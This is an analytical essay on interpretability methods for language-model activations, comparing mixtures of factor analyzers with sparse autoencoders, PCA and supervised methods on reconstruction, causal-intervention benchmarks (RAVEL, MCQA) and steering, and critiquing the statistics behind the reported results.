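Bengio, Monperrus and Larochelle (2006) criticized this duplication in *Non-Local Estimation of Manifold Structure*. They argued that local methods, including mixtures of factor analyzers and mixtures of probabilistic PCA, generalize poorly because they estimate the axes at each point almost entirely from nearby data. The regions of a mixture influence each other mainly by dividing up the data. Learning the axes of one region does not help the mixture estimate those of another.

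They described four conditions that make this a serious problem, alone or in combination:

- **Noise.** Each region needs more data to average out random deviations from the underlying surface.
- **Strong curvature.** The flat pieces have to be smaller, so more of them are necessary.
- **Many local dimensions.** The number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface.
- **Many separate surfaces with little data on each.** The surfaces may have the same structure, but a local method has to learn each one from its own few points.

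Shifting a high-contrast image sideways traces a curved path in pixel space. After a shift of one pixel, the edges no longer overlap their old positions, so the direction of change is almost perpendicular to the previous one. A local linear model therefore needs a new flat piece for nearly every pixel of movement, although one simple rule describes the whole movement.

Their alternative was a neural network that predicts the local axes at a given point. All the training examples train the same network, so what it learns in one area can apply elsewhere. They tested it on 40 short pieces of sine curves with four points each. The error was the squared distance from a point's neighbour to the line predicted at that point, divided by the squared distance between the two points. It averaged 0.81 for local PCA, 0.25 for the shared network and 0.09 for the true tangent.

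In another test, Bengio and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 digits, each with one slightly rotated copy. Although trained only on digits, the network could then rotate a letter M, which local PCA could not do. They report errors of 0.43 for the network and 1.5 for local PCA. But the error as they define it cannot exceed 1, since leaving the prediction at the starting point already gives 1. The 1.5 must be a mistake or use a different scale, so the rotated letter is better evidence than the reported errors.

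This criticism applies less when data is abundant. The tests had four points per curve and two images per digit, whereas the largest mixtures of Shafran and colleagues have an average of 3,125 activations per region, and anyone can collect more by running the network on more text. More data helps with noise and small samples, but much less with high dimension, because halving the width of the pieces along ten axes multiplies their number by 1,024. It also doesn't connect the axes of different regions. If thousands of noun regions each had an axis for singular and plural, a researcher would still have to find and match those axes afterwards.

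#### Sharing loadings in a deep mixture

Another reply is to make regions share loadings. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, fitted an ordinary mixture and then divided each of its regions again. They assigned each data point to its most probable region and sampled its local coordinates from their posterior distribution. They then fitted a second mixture to each region's coordinates, in place of the single Gaussian that the ordinary mixture assumes.

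Let W and μ be the loadings and centroid of an original region, and V and m those of one of its subregions. The noise matrices are Ψ and Φ. In the original space, the subregion has

centroid μ + Wm and covariance Ψ + W(VVᵀ + Φ)Wᵀ.

The whole model is therefore equivalent to an ordinary mixture with many regions, except that all the subregions of a region share one W. Each subregion adds only a small matrix V, because it models the region's local coordinates instead of the full data.

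For their high-dimensional data, Tang and colleagues compared a deep mixture of 20 regions, each with five subregions, to two ordinary mixtures of 100 regions. One ordinary mixture started from the deep mixture and then trained without the sharing constraint, while the other started at random. The table gives the log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better.

| Data | 20 regions | Deep mixture | 100 regions, started from the deep mixture | 100 regions, started at random |
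| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, 24 × 24 pixels | 1,185 | 1,202 | 1,184 | 1,039 |
| Faces, 48 × 48 pixels | 5,159 | 5,242 | 5,161 | 4,299 |
| Small colour photographs | 3,587 | 3,621 | 3,592 | 2,873 |
| Speech | 2,298 | 2,450 | 2,305 | 1,169 |

The deep mixture did best on all four, and randomly rotated faces gave a similar result. The large ordinary mixtures did badly partly because they had far too many axes. For speech, each of the 100 regions had more than 670 axes but only about 300 training vectors on average. Mixtures fitted to activations with ten axes per region should overfit much less.

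A test on small patches of photographs is a closer comparison, because it had two million training examples in only 64 dimensions. On new patches, the ordinary mixture with 200 regions scored 166.5, where higher is better. Adding separate regions until it had five times as many parameters lowered the score to 164.9, while adding subregions with shared loadings, as the deep mixture does, raised it to 169.3. A third layer of subdivision had almost no effect on any of the high-dimensional data sets.

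For activations with 4,096 coordinates, one could fit 1,000 regions with 50 axes each and divide each region into 32 subregions with ten axes each. The loadings would require about 221 million numbers, compared with 1.3 billion for 32,000 separate regions of rank 10. But every subregion's centroid and axes would have to lie in its parent's 50-dimensional subspace, apart from the noise. Subregions with different parents would still share no parameters, so this only partly answers the objection.

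*Non-Local Manifold Parzen Windows* (Bengio, Larochelle and Vincent, 2005) extends sharing from subregions of one parent to the whole space. It places a Gaussian at every training point and uses one neural network, trained on all the data, to predict each Gaussian's shape. However, the axes at any point then depend on this network, which itself needs interpretation.

### Subspaces that apply to every activation

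Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, also look for subspaces of several dimensions, but they divide the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces instead of fitting separate ones to particular regions. Every activation is exactly the sum of its projections onto these subspaces.

The method relies on mutual exclusion. The current and previous tokens can each have only one value at a time, but they can vary separately. Huang and Hahn argue that a network can store mutually exclusive features in the same small subspace, because they never interfere, while features that occur together should have perpendicular directions. Each block would then act like a variable that takes one value at a time.

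To find the blocks, they train a rotation of the activation space:

1. Rotate all activations and divide the new coordinates into blocks.
2. For each activation and each block, find the nearest other activation, measuring distance only within that block.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce these distances.
4. Merge two blocks if their contents remain strongly dependent, and continue training.

The distances are small when a block contains one variable, because many activations share the same value. They are larger when a block mixes parts of several variables, because activations must match on all of them to be close. In an artificial test, a small network stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group. The method found two six-dimensional blocks that separated the groups almost perfectly.

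Huang and Hahn ran five tests on GPT-2 Small, based on earlier studies of how the network performs particular tasks. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a different input and measured how strongly the effect on the output was concentrated in a few blocks. On a scale where 0 means all blocks have equal effects and values near 1 mean one block has nearly all the effect, their blocks averaged 0.71. Blocks made by clustering SAE directions averaged 0.56, two PCA-based versions 0.38 and 0.32, and random blocks 0.21. They reported the best settings they found for their own method, which gives it some advantage. In one test, on where the network stores a person's name, the SAE blocks had the more concentrated raw effect, 0.74 against 0.50.

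At one layer of the network, separate blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. A mixture would have to encode all four in a single region label. If each variable could take 100 values, the blocks would have to represent 400 values in total, but a mixture would need 100 million regions to distinguish every combination. With fewer regions, it would mostly follow whichever variable moves activations farthest. If that is the current token, the mixture would learn the kind of narrow regions that dominate in Gemma.

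Blocks have the same axes for every input, so they can't adapt if the important directions change from one region to another. Huang and Hahn began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and could not interpret some of the smaller ones. They suggested that requiring all blocks to be perpendicular might be one reason.

Fitting a separate mixture in each block would combine the two approaches. Four mixtures of 100 regions each would store 400 regions and describe 100 million combinations. This would work only if the blocks were close to independent, since otherwise the model would assign probability to combinations that never occur.

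### Reconstruction error on real activations

Shafran and colleagues tested the mixtures on Wikipedia activations against existing SAEs and plain k-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest centroid. The values below are mean squared errors per coordinate, so lower is better. Errors from different layers are not comparable because the activations differ in size.

| Network and layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 8,000 | Mixture, 32,000 | K-means, 1,000 centroids | K-means, 8,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
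| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

In the paper's table, the SAEs have a lower error than the largest mixtures at only two of the four layers, although the text describes them as having the lower error in every setting. At layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures have a much lower error than the SAE. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture also does better, by 2.6 per cent. At the other two layers, the SAEs' errors are 26 and 16 per cent below those of the largest mixtures.

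The result at layer 8 of Llama probably doesn't show an advantage of regions. Even k-means with 1,000 centroids has less than a third of the SAE's error there, although it can only replace each activation with one of 1,000 fixed points. An informal experiment in *stefanhex's shortform* found that k-means explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance in activations, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. The much larger gap at layer 8 suggests a problem with this particular SAE or with how it was applied, such as a difference in the scaling of the activations. Comparing the SAE's error with the total variance of the activations would be a quick check.

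At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture has 352,000 columns, more than five times the SAE's roughly 65,000 directions. The mixture with 8,000 regions is closer in size, with 88,000 columns, and its error is 1.8 per cent higher than the SAE's. So the two methods are nearly equal at this layer when they store a similar number of vectors.

Counting only the vectors in use favours the mixture, which describes an activation with a region label and ten numbers, while SAEs usually activate many more directions. At eight bits per number, a mixture of 32,000 regions needs about 95 bits per activation. The same number of bits could encode only four active directions from a dictionary of 65,000. A comparison at equal description length could therefore reverse the results at some layers. The choice of measure also mattered in the earlier tests of image compression.

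The table also shows how much the axes contribute beyond the centroids. At the three layers where rounding isn't a problem, the mixtures' errors are between a quarter and a third lower than those of k-means with the same number of centroids. A mixture of 1,000 regions with ten local axes each does about as well as k-means with 32,000 centroids, or slightly better. But more than two thirds of the k-means error remains after the axes are added, so most of the variation around a centroid is spread over many other directions.

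Shafran and colleagues see diminishing returns beyond 8,000 regions, but going from 1,000 to 8,000 takes three doublings and going from 8,000 to 32,000 takes only two. At layer 6 of Gemma, the error fell by 6.5 per cent per doubling over the first range and 5.5 per cent over the second, so the returns hardly diminished. The slowdown was clearer at layer 18, where the reduction per doubling fell from 4.8 to 2.2 per cent.

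The table has no column for global PCA, so these results don't show how many global axes would match a region label and ten local ones. That comparison would take little compute, and it would test the central claim about local axes more directly than the comparison with SAEs does.

### The interpretability fraction

A model can have a higher reconstruction error and still be easier to understand. To compare the two methods on this, Shafran and colleagues wrote each reconstruction as a sum of terms vᵢ and asked how much of it came from terms that a person could interpret. The interpretability fraction is

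IF = (sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over interpretable terms) / (sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over all terms).

A mixture describes each activation with two terms, the centroid μₖ and the local offset Wₖẑₖ, while an SAE uses one term for every active direction. The reported average over 50 activations per method was 0.96 for mixtures with 8,000 regions and 0.29 for SAEs. About 75 per cent of the active SAE directions were reportedly not interpretable from the context, so weighting the directions by length made little difference.

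Both averages have a spread of ±0.2. For scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.96, the largest possible standard deviation is √(0.96 × 0.04), or 0.196. If the spread is a standard deviation, nearly all the mixture scores must have been close to 0 or 1. Two complete failures and 48 complete successes would give these figures. With 50 activations, the true success rate could then be anywhere from about 87 to 99 per cent. That range is still far above the SAE result, so chance doesn't explain the difference, but the test setup might.

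The comparison used a different standard for each method. An SAE direction counted as interpretable if its published description matched the activation's context. Those descriptions come from the examples that activate a direction most strongly, and may not fit an example that activates it weakly. A language model judged the matches, and its agreement with human annotators was substantial but imperfect (κ = 0.61). Human annotators judged the mixture's local offset, which needed no description and only had to pass the test that compares an activation's nearest and farthest neighbours within the region.

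The number of terms also affects the score. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an activation with 50 directions of equal length, and 15 of them match their descriptions, giving a score of 0.30. If we combined the same directions into two sums and checked only whether the activation resembled its neighbours, both sums might pass, raising the score to 1. The reconstruction would be the same, and we would understand the individual directions no better. The mixture benefits from this kind of grouping because its ten loadings count as a single term.

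The score also depends on where the origin lies. Adding the same constant vector to every activation would shift every centroid by that vector but leave the regions and their members unchanged. If the shift made the centroids longer, their share of the total would grow, and the score of any activation with an interpretable centroid but an uninterpretable offset would rise.

A fairer comparison would apply the neighbour test to both methods, using the SAE's full list of coefficients to find neighbours among the same activations. It would also need two controls, one that finds neighbours using the original activations and one that uses ten random directions within the region. Nearby activations probably share a concept under many measures of distance, so only the local subspace's improvement over these controls should count in its favour.

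## Testing the regions by changing activations

A mixture describes which activations occur, but not how the network uses them. Suppose a later layer depends on an activation x only through uᵀx. If a region's widest axis is perpendicular to u, moving an activation along that axis doesn't affect that layer, however much variance the axis accounts for. Another axis with a thousandth of the variance could determine the network's output, and a mixture with ten axes per region would probably treat it as noise. Likelihood, reconstruction error and readable labels can't show which axes affect the output, because they depend only on the activations and the text that produced them.

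An intervention can test whether a region describes something the network uses. One runs the network on an input, changes an activation at one layer and then runs the remaining layers. If the network does use what the region describes, the output should change as the description predicts. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to several methods and found that SAE directions were no better than the raw coordinates of an activation for controlling a chosen variable, even though SAEs are built to describe activations well.

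Interventions can also mislead. In one test by Mueller and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to store at its last token whether an addition carries a one. But in those pairs of sums, the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. When they used random pairs instead, the effect disappeared.

### Moving towards a centroid or along the local axes

Shafran and colleagues define one intervention for the centroid and one for the local subspace:

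f_μ(x) = (1 − α)x + αμ and f_W(x) = x + Wv.

The centroid intervention moves an activation a fraction α of the way to the centroid μ, so α = 1 replaces the activation with the centroid. The local intervention adds an offset Wv to the activation, where v is a vector of R local coordinates.

Moving an activation towards a centroid multiplies its offset x − μ by 1 − α, so it multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance D² by (1 − α)². Members of a region typically have a D² of about d, the number of dimensions, which suggests setting α = 1 − √(d/D²) to bring the activation to a typical distance. In Llama, where d is 4,096, an activation that starts with a D² of 16,384 reaches a typical distance at α = 0.5. At α = 0.8 its D² is only 655, far smaller than that of almost any real activation. Shafran and colleagues instead try a range of values for α and keep the one that works best.

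In the local intervention, the entries of v are measured in standard deviations, so v = (2, 0, …, 0) moves an activation two standard deviations along the first loading. Because the rotation of the loadings is arbitrary, a better choice for v is the difference between the local coordinates of two real activations in the region.

### The RAVEL and MCQA tasks

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a method can isolate one variable in a network's computation. Each test runs the network on two inputs, a base and a counterfactual, and replaces part of the base's activation with the same part of the counterfactual's. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the network then gives the answer that a simple causal model of the task predicts.

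**RAVEL** uses questions about the continent, country or language of a city. Suppose the base question asks for the continent of Paris and the counterfactual mentions Tokyo. Swapping the continent variable should change the answer from Europe to Asia, while swapping the country or language should not change it. Half of the base questions ask about the swapped variable, so a method has to change the answers to those questions and preserve the answers to the rest.

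**MCQA** uses multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the correct colour stated in the question. According to the causal model, the network first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The aim is to isolate the position, or pointer. For example, the correct option might be third of A, B, C and D in the base, and fourth of E, Z, F and L in the counterfactual. If the swap transfers only the pointer, the network should answer D. An answer of L would mean the swap transferred the letter, and C would mean it had no effect.

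The methods differ in how they choose the part to swap:

- **Desiderata-based masking (DBM)** starts from a given list of features, such as principal axes or SAE directions. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, which sets how much of that feature comes from the counterfactual. Training rewards the predicted answers and gradually pushes the numbers to 0 or 1. In the results, "DBM" by itself means a mask over the raw coordinates.
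- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** has no given list. It uses the predicted answers to train the directions themselves. For the pointer it finds 16 directions, and for each RAVEL variable an eighth of the activation's dimensions, which is 288 in Gemma-2-2B and 512 in Llama.

PCA, SAEs and mixtures all find features without supervision, but rely on a supervised mask to select which features to use. Shafran and colleagues adapted the mask for mixtures so that it first finds the most probable region for an activation, then determines whether to swap the region's identity and each of the local coordinates.

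### Localization results

The table gives each method's percentage score at its best layer. The column for swapping the whole activation comes from Mueller and colleagues, and Shafran and colleagues reported the others.

| Network | Variable | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
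| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA pointer | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
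| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA pointer | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On RAVEL, the mixture beats PCA and SAEs on all six variables and DBM on five. It even scores slightly higher than DAS on the continent in both networks. On the MCQA pointer, it beats SAEs but scores below DBM and far below DAS. Its pointer scores are only about three points above those for swapping the whole activation, which requires no features.

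Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures to the benchmark's training data at every layer, instead of using the twelve large ones trained on general text. The new mixtures have 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. The MCQA training set has only 110 questions, about one per region or fewer. The results therefore don't show whether a mixture fitted to general text would have suitable regions for these tasks.

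The reported score for each variable is the best of four combinations of region count and rank on the benchmark's validation split. For MCQA, this split has 50 questions with several counterfactuals each, so a score near 80 has a standard error of between 3 and 6 points. If the four settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about one standard error too high. Most differences between the mixture, PCA and DBM on the pointer variable are within this margin.

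The other methods' scores come from Mueller and colleagues, who did not search exhaustively for the best settings. The copied scores also differ from their table by up to about three points: the table gives PCA 81 on the Gemma pointer, instead of 77.9, and DAS 83 on the Llama continent, instead of 81.1. With the table's values, the mixture trails PCA on the pointer in both networks and beats DAS only on the continent in Gemma, by less than a point.

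### Removing the loadings or the regions

Shafran and colleagues ran two further tests to see which part of the mixture matters. The first let the mask swap only the centroids, and the second replaced the mixture with a single global factor analyzer of the same rank. The table shows the results for Gemma, with PCA for comparison.

| Features | Continent | Language | Country | MCQA pointer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
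| Full mixture | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| One factor analyzer | same as mixture | same as mixture | same as mixture | 35.0 |
| Global PCA | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |

In Llama, the single factor analyzer reached 34.8 on the pointer, compared with 70.5 for the mixture.

Shafran and colleagues conclude from the centroid test that RAVEL's variables depend on the region, and that the pointer depends on variation within regions. But a single factor analyzer, which has only one region, does just as well on RAVEL, so the RAVEL results provide no evidence that dividing the space into regions helps.

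On MCQA, an intervention that does nothing would be right in a third of cases. The benchmark averages over counterfactuals that change the position of the correct option, its letter or both, and if only the letter changes, the pointer stays the same and so should the answer. The single factor analyzer's 35 per cent is therefore little better than doing nothing, and the 39 per cent for centroids alone isn't much higher.

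PCA is also global and scores about as well as the mixture, so this failure need not mean that the pointer requires regions. Mueller and colleagues state no limit on the number of principal axes, so the mask could choose from as many as the training data support, probably a few hundred. The factor analyzer had 25 or 50. DAS needs only 16 directions, so the pointer fits in a small subspace, but those directions may have too little variance to be among the first 50. A mixture of 100 regions with 25 axes each has 2,500 loadings, and some may point in useful directions because there are so many. One could separate the effect of regions from that of rank by raising the factor analyzer's rank in steps to several hundred and restricting PCA to 25 and 50 axes.

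### An unexplained pattern across layers

The RAVEL scores for the factor analyzer and PCA may also not be comparable. For the continent variable in Gemma, a single factor analyzer with at most 20 axes scores about 86, while PCA scores 70, even though both are global linear methods and PCA has more axes to choose from. A different noise model seems unlikely to account for 16 points. The scores for individual layers also suggest a mismatch. These are the scores for the country variable in Llama, with layers numbered from 0.

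| Layer | 0 | 8 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture | 60 | 47 | 60 | 63 | 63 |
| SAE | 45.0 | 52.0 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 50.7 |
| DBM | 49.2 | 52.6 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 50.7 |

DBM and the SAE do best around the middle of the network, where one would expect the network to represent the country. By the last layer, the network has already used the facts about the city, and both methods' scores fall to 50.7. An intervention with no effect would probably get this score, because half of the base questions ask about another variable and two random cities are rarely in the same country. The SAE's last-layer scores are higher for language (55.9) and continent (62.6), which is consistent with these scores reflecting how often two cities share an answer.

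The mixture has the opposite pattern, with its lowest score in the early middle layers and its highest at the end. Its score stays at 63 from layer 23 to layer 31, while the language and continent scores stay at 67 and 82. An intervention that changed nothing would produce constant scores like these. It would also explain why the full mixture, its centroids alone and a single factor analyzer all have the same score.

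However, a no-effect score of 63 would mean that about 26 per cent of the relevant city pairs in the validation data shared a country, compared with about 1 per cent in the data used for the other methods. That would be a surprising difference between two splits of the same benchmark. Rerunning the evaluation on the same pairs without the intervention would settle this. Until then, the mixture's lead on RAVEL is weak evidence that it isolates these variables. The MCQA scores don't have this problem, since they are far above a third.

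### Steering text towards a region

Steering tests whether an intervention pushes open-ended text towards a concept, while localization tests whether it gives one particular answer. Shafran and colleagues used the centroid intervention to test steering, with prompts and a scoring scale from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods.

| Setting | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Mixtures | the twelve large ones trained on The Pile |
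| Sample | 250 random centroids or SAE directions per layer |
| Starting text | "I think that" |
| Strengths | 15 according to the main text, but the appendix lists 14 |
| Completions | 8 at each strength, up to 50 tokens long |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini, which scored concept and fluency from 0 to 2 |
| Final score | harmonic mean of concept and fluency at the best strength |

The concept score c measures how well a completion matches a written description of the centroid or SAE direction. The harmonic mean of c and a fluency score f is 2cf/(c + f), which is zero if either score is zero. A completion therefore gets a low score if it is fluent text on the wrong subject or just a string of relevant words.

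The comparison included three supervised methods. DiffMeans adds the difference between the average activations on 72 texts that express a concept and those on 72 neutral texts. ReFT-r1, from *AxBench*, trains a direction for each of 500 labelled concepts. Prompting puts a sentence naming the concept before the starting text, without editing the activations.

In Gemma, the mixtures' median final score was about twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but layer 8 was an exception and lowered the average. The mixtures also beat DiffMeans in most settings. Larger mixtures were not consistently better than smaller ones. Prompting and ReFT-r1 beat every unsupervised method, so someone who only wants a model to write about a known concept has little reason to fit a mixture.

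Layer 8 of Llama is also where the mixtures' reconstruction error was furthest below the SAE's, so a lower error did not bring a larger gain in steering.

The mixtures' gains came from the concept score, and their text was usually less fluent. The table gives the average fluency.

| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.967 | 1.004 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
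| DiffMeans | 1.002 | 1.003 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Prompting | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
| Mixture, 1,000 regions | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| Mixture, 8,000 regions | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mixture, 32,000 regions | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.892 |

Shafran and colleagues describe the mixtures as slightly less fluent than the SAEs on average. The difference is clear in Gemma, where the largest mixture scores 0.126 below the SAE at layer 6, a gap of more than seven standard errors. In Llama, the smallest mixture is about as fluent as the SAE. The smallest mixture, with 1,000 regions, is the most fluent of the three at every layer. It is the natural choice for steering because the larger ones don't steer consistently better.

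### What the steering scores compare

The methods steered towards different concepts. Mixtures used descriptions of their own centroids, while SAEs used descriptions of their own directions from Neuronpedia, a public database. DiffMeans used the SAE descriptions, and ReFT-r1 used its own list. Some concepts, such as a mixture region about emotions, are much easier to express after "I think that" than others, such as an SAE direction for closing brackets in program code. A vague description, such as "formal prose", might match many completions even without steering.

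Choosing the best strength also raises the scores. If a direction has no effect and the judge gives 2 per cent of completions a concept score of 1 by chance, the average concept score would be 0.02, but the best of 14 sets of eight completions would average 0.13. The researchers also tried SAE directions with the opposite sign, and the best of the resulting 28 sets would average 0.16. The extra sets favour the SAEs slightly. Choosing the best set also makes low scores hard to interpret, such as the average final scores of 0.12 to 0.24 in the test of intervention types described below.

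Scoring unsteered completions against the same descriptions, and choosing the best set in the same way, would measure this effect. One could also choose the strength using half of the completions and report the score on the other half. More varied starting texts would help, because the eight completions may be nearly identical when the sampling settings allow only the most probable words that together make up 30 per cent of the probability, which is often a single word.

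Testing random SAE directions with automatic labels may also understate what SAEs can do. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE directions. On *AxBench*, these directions performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a network's weights. Shafran and colleagues also sampled the centroids at random, so their comparison is fair in this respect, but it compares typical units of each method rather than the best ones.

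### Regions or interpolation?

The methods also changed activations in different ways. The mixtures moved them part of the way to a centroid, while SAEs, DiffMeans and ReFT-r1 added a multiple of a direction. Shafran and colleagues tried both interventions for mixtures and SAEs at layer 18 of Gemma, using 100 centroids and 100 SAE directions that were not in the main experiment. The table gives the average final scores with their spread.

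| Features | Interpolation | Addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture, 32,000 regions | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.124 ± 0.14 |
| SAE | 0.177 ± 0.19 | 0.195 ± 0.21 |

Mixtures do better than SAEs when the intervention is interpolation, but worse when it is addition. When each method uses its better intervention, the mixture leads by 0.045, or about one and a half standard errors if the spreads are standard deviations. The SAE's performance drops by only 0.018 with interpolation, less than one standard error, though Shafran and colleagues call the drop sharp.

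They explain the mixture's result by saying that a centroid represents an absolute position, so adding it to an activation makes little sense. But the two interventions are closely related:

(1 − α)x + αμ = (1 − α)[x + (α/(1 − α))μ].

Interpolating with strength α therefore gives the same vector as adding α/(1 − α) times the centroid, but multiplied by 1 − α. Llama and Gemma divide the residual stream by its root mean square at the input to each layer, so the next layer receives practically the same input either way. The difference appears only after later layers add their outputs. At α = 0.5, the interpolated activation is half as long as the one produced by addition, so those outputs are twice as large relative to it.

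The large difference between 0.24 and 0.124 could come from this change in length, but the choice of strengths may matter more. All but one of the 14 interpolation strengths lie between 0.15 and 0.6, equivalent to adding between 0.18 and 1.5 times the centroid. The list of strengths for addition runs from 0.4 to 100 and has only three values between 0.18 and 1.5. If the researchers used this list for the centroids, most of the additions were much too strong. If they used the interpolation strengths instead, the strongest addition was equivalent to interpolating with α = 0.44. A fair test would use matching strengths and rescale the result of each addition to the length that interpolation gives.

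Interpolation does have the practical advantage that the same values of α make sense at every layer, because α is a fraction of the distance to the centroid. Adding a fixed multiple of a direction may be a small change at layer 18 of Gemma but a very large one at layer 8 of Llama, where the activations are much smaller.

To find out whether the mixture contributes anything beyond interpolation, one can move the same activations towards other targets:

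- **K-means centroids.** The mixtures started from these. If they steer equally well, fitting loadings and noise added nothing to steering.
- **The average of the 72 concept texts used by DiffMeans.** This is the centroid of a labelled group. It would separate the effect of supervision from that of the intervention.
- **The centroid of a random other region, scored against the original description.** This shows how much of the concept score comes from a vague description or a lenient judge.
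- **The mean of all activations.** Moving towards it weakens whatever is specific to the input without adding a concept, which would show how much fluency interpolation costs by itself.

### Are the local axes local in their effects?

The steering benchmark used only centroids, so it did not test the axes within a region. The evidence for those axes comes from examples, which Shafran and colleagues present as qualitative. In a region for American cities at layer 22 of Llama, moving an activation to the centroid made names such as Newark, Omaha and Honolulu more likely. Adding one loading promoted "downtown" and "Harlem", and adding another promoted words for suburbs.

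They also report that adding a loading often promotes the same kind of narrower theme when the activation comes from outside the region. This makes the loadings more useful for steering but weakens the case for regions. If the suburb loading has the same effect on an activation about cooking or law, it acts as a global direction that the mixture found within one region, and a global method could have found it too.

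A direct test would add the same offset Wv to activations inside and outside the region and compare how much it raises the probability of the expected words. It should also include two random offsets of the same length, one from the region's local subspace and one from outside it. The results would support a causal role for the regional axes if their effect were clearly larger, or different in kind, inside their own region. If the effect were the same everywhere, the regions could still describe well where activations lie, but the network would not depend on them to process the offset.
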